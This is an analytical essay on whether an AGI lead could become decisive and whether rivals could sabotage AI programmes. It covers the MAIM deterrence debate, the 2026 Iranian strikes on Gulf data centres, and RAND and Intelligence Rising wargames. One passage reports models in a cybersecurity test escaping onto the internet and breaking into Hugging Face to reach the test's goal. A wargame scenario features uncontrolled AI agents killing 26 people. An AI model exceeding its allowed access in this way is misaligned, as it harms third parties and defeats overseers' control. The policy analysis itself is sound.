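Most technological leads fade because rivals copy the leader and invest. *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a RAND report (Sytsma 2026), examines when a lead in AGI would grow instead. Its model has two economies, a leader and a follower, and tracks the gaps between them in AI quality, AI use and computing hardware. Some versions track other capital separately. Each gap usually shrinks on its own, but a gap in one area can widen the others. Better AI is useful for more jobs, wider use produces experience that improves the AI, and the extra income pays for more hardware.

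If hardware is plentiful, and leaving out the initial head start, the core of the model is two equations. Let x be the gap in quality and z the gap in use:

- Yearly change in x = λₓx + βz
- Yearly change in z = ρx + λ_z z

The two λ terms are the rates at which each gap would grow or shrink by itself. A λₓ of −0.2, for example, means that a gap in quality shrinks at a rate of 20 per cent a year if nothing adds to it. β measures how much quality improves with wider use, and ρ measures how much use widens with better quality. Even when both λs are negative, the lead grows if βρ is greater than λₓλ_z.

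In one of Sytsma's examples, AI progress stalls. Both λs are −0.25, β is 0.05 and ρ is 0.1. The follower catches up because βρ (0.005) is less than the product of the λs (0.0625). In another example, both λs are −0.2, but β and ρ are both 0.9. The lead grows even without an intelligence explosion, because βρ (0.81) is greater than the product of the λs (0.04). In an intelligence explosion, λₓ is positive, which means that better AI speeds up its own improvement by more than the follower gains from copying. The lead then grows whatever the values of β and ρ.

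A shortage of chips holds back the follower more than the leader if the leader spends its extra income on more chips fast enough. Otherwise, the shortage could help the follower by slowing the leader down.

Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations, giving the leader a head start of 3 to 24 months and drawing most of the other values at random from wide ranges. In about 21 per cent of the runs, the lead faded. In about 51 per cent, the leader's income was at least 100 times the follower's within 20 years. In the other 28 per cent, the lead was growing slowly, and the leader was on average about 30 per cent richer than the follower after 20 years.

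These percentages depend heavily on the ranges Sytsma chose, so they are not forecasts. Sytsma let λₓ vary evenly from −0.3 to 0.5, which made AI progress self-reinforcing by assumption in about five runs in eight. A hundredfold gap appeared in roughly 78 per cent of those runs and only 5 per cent of the others. If the chance of self-reinforcing progress were one in five instead, the overall chance of a hundredfold gap would fall from 51 per cent to about 20. The length of the head start mattered less. When investment responded quickly, extending the head start from 3 months to 24 raised the share of hundredfold gaps from 46 to 62 per cent.

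Sytsma also tested what a follower could achieve by intervening once the leader was five times richer. A moderate effort to slow both the leader's AI progress and its hardware growth prevented a hundredfold gap in about two-thirds of the runs without self-reinforcing progress, but in only 6 per cent of those with it. Earlier action worked better, which is bad for stability because it gives a follower that believes the model a reason to act before it has good evidence that the leader is pulling away.

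In the model, AI can replace human workers completely and nobody loses control of it. The model leaves out alliances and war. Sytsma cautions that economic dominance does not amount to the power to coerce, and North Korea is a good example. A hundredfold economic gap would be only a tenth of the gap between North Korea and its two main adversaries. Even with self-reinforcing progress, a hundredfold gap took about ten years on average to appear in the model, so the follower would have time to improve its nuclear forces.

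### How large the lead is in late 2026

The best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are Chinese and some months behind the best American models. The real gap may be larger because American companies have stronger models they have not released, although Chinese companies may be holding models back too.

The best evidence that AI has begun to speed up its own development comes from METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems. Anthropic gave METR access to internal data for *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research. Outsiders cannot fully check these estimates because Anthropic redacted most of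 the evidence METR found most informative.

METR also analysed OpenAI's published figures on pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026) calculates that loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025, though standard scaling laws would have suggested a slowdown. But Anthropic's Jared Kaplan argues in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that such measures miss much of what makes models capable, so the capabilities a government would fear may not be improving seven times faster.

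These figures make a positive λₓ more plausible but don't establish it. Sytsma got the upper limit of 0.5 by assuming that automated research would make software progress four times as fast, that half of this progress would matter for general quality, and that a quarter of the leader's gain would survive copying. If automated research only doubles the speed of progress, as METR estimated for Anthropic, the same formula gives a λₓ of about 0.17, and the gap in quality would double every four years. This calculation is rough because METR measured something slightly different, and it assumes that only the leader's research speeds up. If Chinese laboratories get nearly as much help from their own AI, the gap might not grow at all.

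Faster progress can also widen a leader's advantage without making it last longer. Suppose a follower stays six months behind while the leader starts to improve twice as fast. The difference in ability between their best systems doubles, but the leader still has each new ability to itself for only six months. That would be too short a time to build an orbital missile defence, but it might be enough to prepare a cyberattack.

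America's lead over China is much larger in hardware than in models. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (2026), the research group Epoch AI estimated that one of China's largest AI data centres has about 7 per cent of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. This compares only two sites, so the gap between the countries could be larger or smaller. China has plenty of electricity, but Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia, and its best ones use more energy for the same work. Chinese companies have also used Nvidia chips in data centres abroad, but a new American rule restricts this. The Chinese company Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses those chips entirely, according to unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten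 Chinese AI model development* (2026).

Copying may help explain how companies with less hardware have stayed so close. They can read published research and use distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a better one. Thieves could take the finished model itself, which is only a set of files. These methods can close the gap in quality, but they do not supply chips.

If China stole an American superintelligence but could run only 7 per cent as many copies as the United States, the American monopoly would end. The United States' larger number of copies would still give it a large advantage in economic growth and in mass-producing weapons, but it might matter much less for finding a flaw in an enemy's network, where a few copies could be enough.

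METR's estimates and the shortage of Chinese chips therefore suggest a widening lead, while the short lag between models suggests diffusion. These findings are compatible, because the lag reflects past progress, and faster research and more hardware may take time to affect it. The lag could also grow if American companies kept more of their best models private and prevented distillation and theft.

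If the lag stays at a few months, the follower could probably wait out a monopoly instead of risking a war to prevent it. But the leader might be able to use even a short monopoly to cripple the follower's AI programme, and so make the monopoly last.

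## Whether an attack could stop an AI programme

A leader or follower that wanted to cripple the other's AI programme would need an attack that worked and had lasting effects. Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), which Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang proposed in 2025, depends on such attacks being feasible. Its critics doubt that they are, and many also think that threatening such attacks would make war more likely.

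### The case for MAIM

Hendrycks and colleagues expect a state that sees a rival racing towards superintelligence to disable the rival's project rather than wait. If the rival loses control of its system, the watching state may not survive, and if the rival keeps control, it may be able to dominate everyone else.

Bargaining theory leaves out the danger that the leader could lose control of its AI. A country that trusts the leader's intentions, as Britain trusts those of the United States, can still doubt the leader's competence. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to MAIM's critics, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) say that even allies would have good reason to worry if a state let AI systems design their own successors with little supervision.

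States attacking an AI programme would start with espionage, go on to covert sabotage and then open cyberattacks, and strike data centres only if the milder measures failed. Hendrycks and colleagues think sabotage is easy enough that MAIM already describes the situation of the leading AI powers, whether or not their governments have adopted it as a policy.

Hendrycks and Khoja give several reasons for thinking that AI projects are vulnerable. The most advanced ones need billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in data centres so large and hot that developers cannot easily put them underground. Security at most AI companies is lax. The supply chains for the best chips are so fragile that a powerful state could block them for months or years. A company could fix these weaknesses, but doing so would take time and money away from its research, and it might fall behind its competitors.

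Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, complain that it is unclear whether MAIM is a prediction or a recommendation. In a comment on the essay, a defender of the proposal conceded that the original paper could have been clearer and said MAIM is both. The defender argued that AI projects are vulnerable now and that states should try to keep them that way, even if future systems need less concentrated computing.

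AI projects are probably vulnerable to attack, but it is less clear that this vulnerability deters anyone. Hendrycks and Khoja themselves report that most of the leading AI companies plan to automate AI research fully, which is what MAIM is most supposed to discourage. Companies might stop short if a foreign government made a specific threat, but so far the general possibility of sabotage does not seem to have changed their plans.

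### How MAIM differs from nuclear deterrence

Under mutual assured destruction (MAD), two nuclear powers each have a secure second strike and threaten to retaliate, so neither attacks. Neither needs to worry much about how many new missiles the other is designing, provided enough of its own would survive an attack.

Under MAIM, a state attacks before anyone has attacked it, because it thinks its rival's project is becoming too dangerous. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that this differs from MAD. They call MAIM "preemption" and compare it to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme, though most of the attacks they describe would be preventive by the usual definition. They consider it unfair to judge MAIM by the conditions for MAD, because MAIM does not need forces that can survive a first strike. The victim does not even need to know who attacked, because a project likely to fail is a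 bad investment whoever ruins it.

In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr argues that MAIM reverses the lesson of the Cold War. Peace then depended on neither side being able to gain from striking first, but MAIM would make striking first a standing policy.

Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr raised the more basic problem in 2025 that a state loses its AI project whether it gives the project up or carries on and suffers sabotage. If it would lose about as much either way, it might as well race.

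Suppose superintelligence would be worth 10 to the state that built it, the project costs 1, and sabotage would stop it with probability s. The state gains by racing if 10(1 − s) is greater than 1, so the threat of sabotage deters it only if the chance of success is above 90 per cent. If successful sabotage also did damage worth 4, such as wrecked equipment or a wider economic loss, the threshold would fall to about 64 per cent. Greater damage would be a stronger deterrent, but it would also give the victim more reason to retaliate.

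Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM would be useful even against a state determined to race. The threat could steer that state away from the riskiest methods and force it to spend money on defences. Small attacks could show it how seriously its rivals took the matter. If it still kept fortifying its project, its rivals would have ample evidence of its intentions.

Some of this is convincing, particularly the point about the cost of defences. But a small attack can only serve as a warning if the victim knows who carried it out. Otherwise, the victim might mistake sabotage of a training run for a bug. MAIM therefore needs attribution when it relies on warnings, but not when it relies on making projects fail. Fortification is also poor evidence of aggression, since a state that only feared sabotage would fortify its projects too. Frelinger and Mueller see resilience as a way to prevent conflict,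 while Hendrycks and Khoja want states to avoid hardening that others could see as a drastic escalation.

### Seeing how far a rival has got

A government that threatens to stop a project at a certain point has to know when the project reaches it. Wildeford and Delaney doubt that it would know. Developers might spread training over many sites or hide a data centre, and even if they worked openly, outsiders might not be able to tell how dangerous a system was. Rehman and his co-authors feared that each side would watch the other "with an intensity verging on paranoia", which could produce "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

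Hendrycks and Khoja agree that poor visibility makes conflict more likely, but they blame the race to superintelligence rather than MAIM. They argue that frightened states would spy on and sabotage each other even if nobody had proposed MAIM. MAIM would at least encourage them to agree on ways to check where chips are and to let AI-assisted inspectors into data centres.

This is a good answer to the charge that MAIM creates the danger. It does less to show that MAIM would work, because the two sides would need to agree on inspections and may not. A doctrine could also make matters somewhat worse, because a government that had publicly promised to sabotage dangerous projects would be under pressure to act on ambiguous intelligence when it could otherwise wait.

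*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025), a research agenda from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), examines a similar scenario called "Threat of Sabotage". According to the paper, its stability depends on how well states can see and sabotage each other's projects, and on the "breakout time", which is how long a state would need to advance secretly beyond the level that others tolerate. The others have to detect and stop the attempt within that time.

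Suppose breakout takes 90 days. If a rival needs 40 days to notice, 30 to decide and 30 to prepare an attack, it acts on day 100, which is too late. If it has prepared the attack in advance, it acts on day 70. States therefore have a reason to place their means of sabotage early, during ordinary competition, and a victim that discovered them might reasonably think an attack was about to start. Hendrycks and Khoja expect cyber forces to make such preparations anyway, because that is their job.

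Estimates of the breakout time vary widely. David Abecassis, another critic, suggests that superintelligence could follow within days or weeks once AI fully automated its own development. Hendrycks and Khoja say most projections give months to years, and that states could agree on an earlier limit if that period turned out to be too short. Their reply doesn't depend on the exact figure, but an earlier limit would prohibit more ordinary work, and governments would find it harder to accept.

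Mazarr points out that if a state reached superintelligence very quickly, before anyone attacked, it might then be able to prevent an attack altogether. A state that thought it was close would therefore have reason to hurry, and its rivals to strike early.

Barnett and Scher also warn that the last steps might need little computing. An initial training run on an enormous number of chips is hard to hide, but if a developer could get dangerous abilities by further training an existing model, the work might fit in a much smaller facility and give no warning. They suggest that states could lengthen breakout times by dismantling data centres, as the great powers scrapped warships under the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922. If AI systems able to automate research already existed, though, states might have to delete those too, and it would be very hard to prove that nobody had kept a copy.

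In Barnett and Scher's scenario, AI projects need enough security to keep terrorists from stealing dangerous models, but not so much that rival governments cannot watch and sabotage the projects. A company can probably make theft harder for everyone, but it would struggle to keep out criminals while remaining open to Chinese intelligence.

### Deciding when to strike

Even a government with perfect intelligence on a rival's AI programme would have to decide how much progress was too much. Wildeford and Delaney compare the problem to slicing a salami. A nuclear attack is unmistakable, but each advance in AI is only slightly larger than the last, so no single one seems worth a war.

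Hendrycks and Khoja propose that states should not tolerate a rival using a huge fleet of AI systems to develop the next generation of AI with no people involved. They call this process an "intelligence recursion" and distinguish it from today's research, in which AI assists people.

That distinction may be hard to apply. Suppose the share of research decisions that people make in a laboratory falls from half to a tenth and then to a hundredth. The laboratory could keep a few people signing off on experiments and truthfully say it had not crossed the line, even though its progress might be nearly as fast as if it had. METR already attributes most of the recent acceleration at Anthropic to help from AI. A foreign government could hardly measure the remaining human share from outside.

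Hendrycks and Khoja also argue that deterrence does not need precise limits. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, without saying how destructive it would have to be, and nobody has tested the threat by bringing down the American power grid. Laws likewise use vague words such as "reasonable" and still affect how people behave. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that a threat to attack when a rival reaches "AGI" would be too vague, and expect governments to clarify the limits by talking to each other.

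Both comparisons have weaknesses. An attacker can stay well within the limit on cyberattacks with little loss by leaving the power grid alone, but an AI company would have to give up some of its most valuable research to stay well within an unclear limit. Courts decide what is reasonable when people disagree, but no court could settle such a dispute between the United States and China before one of them acted.

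The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) argues that the gap between the American and Chinese systems is what matters, so China would not be powerless against the United States just because the Americans reached superintelligence a week earlier. This gives a follower some reason to delay an attack, since it does not need to attack at all if it stays close. But it would have to judge the progress of two programmes instead of one, and if progress accelerated, a small lead in time could become a large lead in ability.

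Mazarr thinks the absence of a threshold is mostly good news. He expects superintelligence to come through many small steps and to arrive in some fields well before others, so there would be no moment when one side was about to gain absolute control. If he is right, an attacker would have no obvious time to strike and no pressing need to. The danger is that leaders may expect a sudden leap even if progress is gradual, and Mazarr acknowledges that this belief could tempt them to attack.

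### How much an attacker would have to destroy

Critics and defenders of MAIM often seem to have different targets in mind. Mazarr, repeating a point from his earlier work with Rehman and Mueller, says that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and Khoja are thinking mainly of a few enormous data centres that a superintelligence project could not continue without.

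The number of sites matters a great deal if the attacker must disable all of them. An attacker with an independent 90 per cent chance of disabling each site has a 59 per cent chance of disabling all of five sites, but only about a 0.5 per cent chance of disabling all of fifty. But an attacker that wants a delay does not have to disable every site. Suppose a project would finish in six months with all its computers, the work can move freely to any that survive, and the victim replaces none of those it loses. The results would be as follows.

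| Share of computing destroyed | Time to finish | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| 25 per cent | 8 months | 2 months |
| 50 per cent | 12 months | 6 months |
| 80 per cent | 30 months | 24 months |
| 95 per cent | 10 years | 9 years 6 months |

Destroying half the computers would delay the programme only a little. An attacker would have to destroy most of them to delay it by years, and the victim would replace some of its losses. If the victim could rebuild everything in a year and a half, even destroying all the computers could not delay the programme much longer than that.

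The share should probably be of all the suitable computers in the country, rather than of those working on the dangerous project. A government facing an emergency could take chips away from companies that use them to answer customers' questions. If the project used only a fifth of the country's computing, an attacker could destroy its whole site and still leave the government four times as much elsewhere. Moving the project might take weeks or months, since a training run needs fast connections between chips and not every data centre has them.

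An attack on the supply of chips would take longer to have an effect, because existing computers would keep running. But combined with strikes on data centres, it could extend a delay from months to years. It would also hurt countries outside the dispute, because much of the world's electronics industry depends on the same few suppliers. A follower that relied on those suppliers would damage its own programme too.

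### What survives the loss of a building

A trained model is a set of files, and so are the programs and notes researchers used to make it. Wildeford and Delaney point out that developers could rebuild a destroyed data centre or move training elsewhere, and that work on algorithms depends less and less on location. Even an unfinished training run could survive an attack, because developers save copies of the model as they go.

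Hendrycks and Khoja do not dispute that knowledge would survive. They say MAIM only has to hold back superintelligence "for some years", until states have built a more reliable system of mutual checks. This is a reasonable aim, but attacks would have to keep succeeding. If each successful attack delayed the programme by six months, a three-year delay would require six successes in a row. If each attack had an 80 per cent chance of success, the chance that all six would succeed is about 26 per cent.

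Later attacks would probably be harder. Barnett and Scher ask whether each side might strengthen its defences after every incident until no method of sabotage worked, making the arrangement unstable in the long run. Bombing is harder to prevent than hacking, but it may not delay a programme for long. American estimates of how far the 2025 strikes set back Iran's nuclear programme ranged from a few months to two years. A country that was bombed repeatedly might also go to war.

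The timing of an attack also matters, because developers need far less computing power to run a few copies of a finished system than to train it. A strike just before training finishes could cause a long delay, while the same strike a month later might only reduce how many copies the developer could run.

The defender of MAIM who commented on Wildeford and Delaney's essay counted stealing a model as a kind of sabotage, because it narrows the gap between the two states. The victim cannot undo a theft by rebuilding, as it could if a building were destroyed.

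### The strikes on data centres in the Gulf

The war with Iran has provided some evidence about physical attacks. On 1 March 2026, Iranian drones directly struck two Amazon Web Services (AWS) data centres in the United Arab Emirates (UAE). Another drone landed near an AWS site in Bahrain and damaged it. According to Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers in the UAE*, the Uptime Institute, which studies data centres, considers this the first confirmed military attack on a very large cloud provider.

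AWS reported structural damage, loss of power and, in some places, water damage from firefighting. The strikes took two of the three "availability zones" in its UAE region offline. Availability zones are groups of data centres kept separate so that if one fails, the others can take over. Kahn (2026), in Fortune, described failures in banking, payments and other services.

AWS warned within days that recovery would be "prolonged". *AWS 'Unable To Restore' Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (Haranas, 2026) reports that in mid-September, more than six months later, AWS said it could not restore data held only in one of the UAE zones or only in Bahrain. It was still working on the other affected zones and had no date for replacing the damaged infrastructure. InfoQ's *AWS Cannot Restore Data Held Only in Damaged Middle East Availability Zones* (2026) adds that the damage in Bahrain affected several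 zones at once, which was more than AWS had designed its services to withstand.

Customers recovered much better than the buildings did. AWS said most had re-established their operations in other regions, using backups or data they could still reach. Iran later claimed to have hit the Bahrain site again, with cruise missiles. Morales, writing for Tom's Hardware, saw no effect on Amazon's services because the company had moved its customers away long before. The Revolutionary Guards, the Iranian force behind the attacks, had also claimed in April to have struck an Oracle data centre in Dubai and "destroyed" Amazon's in Bahrain. IntelliNews noted that nobody could verify those claims at the time.

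Iran does not seem to have been trying to stop the development of AI. The Revolutionary Guards said they attacked Amazon because it supported the American military. *Iran*, an article on the German technology news site Heise, cautions that Iran may have hit the buildings by accident and made up this explanation afterwards. An Iranian news agency then published a list of "legitimate targets" that included the offices and infrastructure of Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, according to RUSI's *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*, so at least the later threats were deliberate.

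Iran came closest to threatening an AI project in April, when a spokesman for the Revolutionary Guards named Stargate, a $30 billion AI data centre in Abu Dhabi, as a target. But Tech Newsday's *Iran threatens AI data centres amid escalating infrastructure conflict* (2026) reports that he threatened to attack it only if the United States or Israel hit Iran's power facilities. Iran was threatening an expensive building to deter those strikes, and a refinery would presumably have served the same purpose.

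These strikes support both sides of the argument about MAIM. A country much weaker than the United States used drones to put large data centres out of action for at least half a year, so Hendrycks and Khoja are right that such buildings are vulnerable. But the work mostly continued elsewhere, as Wildeford and Delaney would expect. A project to train the most advanced AI would be harder to move than a bank's records, because few places have enough spare chips. Its developer might have to wait for a new building or take capacity from its customers.

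The Gulf is also a much easier target than the American or Chinese mainland. Iran was firing at nearby countries that had no nuclear weapons, and the war had already begun, so Iran had little reason to worry that hitting a data centre would start one.

### Whether sabotage would stay limited

An attack on American or Chinese soil would carry a greater risk. Wildeford and Delaney note that the American government's 2018 Nuclear Posture Review said the United States might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. China would have to consider that before launching a cyberattack on an American project, and even more before firing missiles at one. It might decide that American dominance was the smaller danger, in which case its threat of sabotage would not be credible and the United States could ignore it.

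Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a bid for superintelligence can count as an act of war, so a state that sabotages one is defending itself. They admit that few people see it this way yet, but expect attitudes to change as security officials come to understand the stakes. They note that mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930. They also want governments to agree on a ladder of responses in advance, so that a small attack does not lead directly to a large war.

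Attitudes may well change, but both sides would have to change theirs in time. If the Chinese government saw an American training run as an act of war while the American government saw it as ordinary business, China could attack, and the Americans would regard it as the aggressor, a view that current law would mostly support.

Hendrycks and Khoja's example of the power grid also counts against them. They cite the vague American threat of nuclear retaliation for attacks on the grid as proof that deterrence works without precise limits. If that threat protects the grid, the United States could protect data centres too by declaring its AI industry critical infrastructure. MAIM works only if governments fear sabotage enough to stop racing but are not so willing to retaliate that nobody dares to attempt it. The defender in the comments called threats of all-out retaliation "effective hardening"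 and considered them a plausible, though destabilising, way to subvert MAIM.

Covert sabotage is the form of attack least likely to start a war, and it may be the one states would try. A government that suspected a rival of sabotaging its programme but could not prove it might prefer to repair the damage quietly. However, the attacker might not know whether the sabotage had worked, and could then relax too early or move on to a more violent attack unnecessarily.

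States without much of an AI industry might skip the lower steps of the ladder. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that a country such as Russia might prefer preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' projects or stealing their best models. They offer this as a reason to give such countries milder ways to protect themselves. The leader would therefore also have to consider nuclear powers other than its closest competitor.

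### When the leader is the attacker

Most of this debate is about China attacking an American project. If the leader instead attacked a follower to preserve its monopoly, some of the obstacles would be smaller. The follower would probably have fewer computers to destroy, and if it were China, American restrictions on chip exports would make lost equipment harder to replace. If each country lost half its computing, a leader that could replace half its original stock each year would recover in one year, while a follower that could replace only a tenth each year would need five.

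However, the leader's experience of building its own system could mislead it about its rival's progress. The first superintelligence might need the largest data centre in the world, but a follower could reach the same point with far fewer chips, because methods improve and it could learn from the leader's models or steal them. Barnett and Scher's concern about small, inconspicuous training runs is therefore especially serious for a leader that wants to keep its monopoly for a long time.

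The follower's knowledge would be no easier to destroy than the leader's. Copies of China's open-weight models exist all over the world, so an American strike could reduce the number of chips running them in China but could not deprive China of the models. A leader's first strike could probably cause a longer delay than a follower's could, but each later strike would probably be less useful.

The risk of escalation depends much more on nuclear forces than on who is ahead in AI. If the United States bombed China, China could retaliate against American cities, whether the aim had been to preserve an American monopoly or to prevent a Chinese one. A leader would have an advantage in such a conflict only if its AI had already weakened the follower's nuclear deterrent, or if the follower believed it had. A follower that believed this might see the bombing of its data centres as the start of a disarming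 strike and use its nuclear weapons while it still could.

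## How officials reason in exercises and what governments do

Karl Mueller argues in his essay for Kreps and colleagues that leaders' beliefs about AI matter more than the facts. If he is right, technical analysis alone cannot predict an attack. Leaders rarely explain what would make them go to war, so the evidence on their beliefs is indirect. It comes from how officials and others behave in simulated crises, what governments say about the AI race, and what governments have done so far.

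### RAND's "Day After AGI" exercises

RAND runs a series of exercises called "Day After AGI". Rich Girven, writing for the team behind them, counted 52 runs of nine scenarios in about a year. He said the aim was preparedness rather than prediction.

Each exercise takes two hours. Ten to 16 people play the senior officials who advise the American president in a security crisis, and nobody plays China. The players hear about a crisis 12 to 18 months in the future, discuss it, learn how it has developed, and recommend what the president should do. RAND writes both briefings in advance, so the players' first decisions do not change what happens next.

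*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six runs of a scenario called "Two Moonshots". Players first read intelligence reports that the Chinese Communist Party had decided to spend $200 billion on reaching AGI within 12 months. They then learned that a leading American company said it had crossed a threshold that amounted to AGI, and wanted direct help from the government. The first briefing gave players a possible motive to attack, because a rival might soon get AGI unless they stopped it. The second also gave them a possible lead to preserve, because their own country might already have AGI.

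Players' recommendations depended heavily on whether they thought the first to build AGI would gain an advantage. Those who expected one favoured more aggressive responses, which would have required the government to bypass its usual procedures. These views also affected how seriously players considered measures that might help American AI but make relations with China less stable. Players who worried more about falling behind China than about AI's dangers to humanity wanted to speed up American progress or counter China's, while those who worried more about safety would have given up some of the American advantage to reach an understanding with China.

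This fits Burdette and Demelash's view that attacks are most likely when leaders expect a lasting first-mover advantage. But "aggressive" need not mean violent, and players often suggested investing in AI, relaxing energy regulations and giving developers access to sensitive data. The exercises also don't show that belief in a first-mover advantage caused the tougher recommendations, because people who already wanted to be tough on China may have accepted that belief because it supported their position. RAND could test this by telling a random half of the groups that experts expected the advantage to last, and the other half that experts expected it to fade.

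Players also wanted the government to be able to find out quickly whether AGI would give its owner a lasting advantage. Without that ability, real officials would have to rely on their existing opinions.

Another scenario, "Robot Insurgency", shows how much can depend on whom officials blame. Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) describe four runs of it in a separate report, also titled *Infinite Potential*. In the scenario, a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots and infrastructure kills 26 people in Los Angeles, and the government cannot tell who is responsible. A week later, players learn that AI agents outside anyone's control carried out the attack.

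Before they knew this, players wanted very different responses depending on whom they suspected. If China was responsible, they considered the attack an act of war and wanted to forestall Chinese action elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. If a rogue AI was responsible, they wanted to work with China at once to lock down networks. They thought doing both would be very hard. Not knowing whether more attacks were coming also pushed them towards aggressive responses.

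A mistake of this kind is now plausible. According to CSIS's *Red Kraken*, OpenAI revealed in July 2026 that models taking a cybersecurity test had got onto the internet and broken into Hugging Face, an online community for AI developers, to achieve the test's goal. If the victim had been a Chinese AI company, China might have concluded that the United States was sabotaging its AI programme.

Many of the players in these exercises were not officials. Smith and colleagues' figures for the four runs add up to 50 participants: 7 current or former senior officials, 10 current or former government staff, and 33 analysts from RAND and elsewhere, 15 of them junior. One run had only one participant from government. The results therefore reflect the reasoning of Washington's policy experts at least as much as that of its decision-makers. Shenk, Chessen and colleagues (2026) report on ten exercises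 with 119 participants, but those were about an AI-generated virus and reveal little about attacks on a rival's AI.

### Attacks in *Intelligence Rising*

In RAND's exercises, no rival can hit back, but *Intelligence Rising*, a role-playing game by researchers in Britain and the United States, has opposing sides. Two teams usually play the American and Chinese governments, and two play technology companies such as Alphabet and Tencent. Each turn, the teams choose their actions without knowing what the others have chosen, and they can keep some of their own actions secret. A facilitator decides what happens, partly by rolling dice.

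*Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) draws lessons from 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024. In "quite a few" games, the side in second place attacked to stop the leader from achieving the most advanced AI in the game. In one typical kind of attack, China and Tencent hacked Alphabet to halt its research or steal the results. Players used nuclear weapons in a few games. In about a third of the more recent games, competition over computing power led China to invade Taiwan and seize its chip factories. Disrupting the supply of chips tended to slow AI progress rather than stop it.

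The three facilitators became much more worried about war as they ran more games. They fear that a state about to lose the race would see its rival's system as a threat to its existence and feel justified in attacking.

These were denying attacks, which Burdette and Demelash consider less likely than preserving attacks. But the game can hardly be used to test that ranking, because it ends when the most advanced AI arrives, so a leader with a monopoly gets little or no chance to use force to keep it. The ending also encourages attacks, because a team that attacks in the last turn does not face retaliation and may have no other way to win.

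There are other reasons not to treat the games as a forecast. "Quite a few" doesn't give a rate, and the facilitators filled in record forms for only 17 of the 43 games. Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge that the facilitators also helped design the game, decided how actions turned out and wrote the paper. Most players came from the United States and Europe, and none of the in-person games took place in China. The facilitators noticed that even Americans had trouble switching from playing a president of one party to one of the other, and a British student's idea of what Xi Jinping would do is even less reliable.

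The games and exercises show that informed people think of attacking when they are losing, and that their expectations about AI affect how far they would go, but not how often leaders would order an attack. They also make the danger easier to believe in than it would be in reality. In *Intelligence Rising*, the rules guarantee that very powerful AI is possible. The players in "Two Moonshots" could doubt what the company told them, but they had come to spend two hours on the subject. A real president would have to be persuaded to take the danger seriously while dealing with everything else.

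### American talk of winning

American leaders often speak as though AI were a race with one winner. Rendall and colleagues quote President Trump as declaring that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and that the United States leads China and will continue to. In 2024, a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note in *Against racing to AGI* (2025) that the Trump administration's AI Action Plan has "Winning the Race" in its title and calls it "imperative" that the United States and its allies win.

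According to The Washington Times (2025), senators were also told at a hearing in March 2025 that AGI might give the first country to build it a decisive advantage through a "wonder weapon".

It is less clear that American leaders believe this. "Winning" can mean selling more chips and software, setting technical standards or having the best models, and none of these would let one country dictate terms to another. Companies also have commercial reasons to talk about a race. OpenAI, for example, has argued that restricting the use of copyrighted material would hurt the United States in an AGI race with China. *Against racing to AGI* itself doubted in 2025 that such a race had begun, despite the rhetoric.

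Some lawmakers seem more worried that the American lead is short than hopeful that it will be decisive. Defense One (2026) reported in July on a war game for members of Congress whose scenarios included an AI-assisted misinformation campaign and an attempt to trick an AI system into following malicious instructions. Representative Michael McCaul said that China was three to five months behind, which was "not very long, in my judgment". He was concerned about how much damage Anthropic's Mythos model could do in the wrong hands. Someone who thinks this way might want better security and tighter export controls, but has little reason to expect a lasting monopoly.

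Frelinger and Mueller warn that expecting an overwhelming and enduring first-mover advantage could drive an all-out race, whether or not the expectation is correct. American slogans could have a similar effect in Beijing, where leaders cannot easily tell whether Trump means market share or domination and might prepare for the worse possibility.

### How China may see the race

Chinese leaders could see the race in at least three ways, and only the third gives them much reason to attack. They could expect a long competition in which using AI widely matters as much as having the best model. They could plan, as Mueller has suggested, to be a "fast follower" that lets the Americans pay for the breakthroughs and then copies them. Or they could fear that the United States is about to leave them permanently behind.

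The evidence mostly supports the first. Michael Mazarr writes in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that, according to most reports on official Chinese perceptions, Chinese experts do not think a moment of profound strategic disadvantage is approaching. They consider applying and spreading AI as important as the capability of the best models. They also think open-source models, although less powerful, can win China influence over the AI systems other countries use. Rendall and colleagues also find that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence.

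Chinese scholars acknowledge the rivalry over AI. Tsinghua CISS, a security studies centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, describes AI as a foundation of economic and military power and says that "No major power wants to fall behind." It also argues that instability caused by AI in one country can quickly spread to others through cyber operations, biological research or autonomous weapons, and that China and the United States should hold high-level talks on AI safety.

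That is some evidence against panic, but scholars writing in English for foreign readers would probably not announce that China was losing or might attack. If Chinese leaders were afraid, their fear would appear in private discussions and military plans long before it appeared in such an article.

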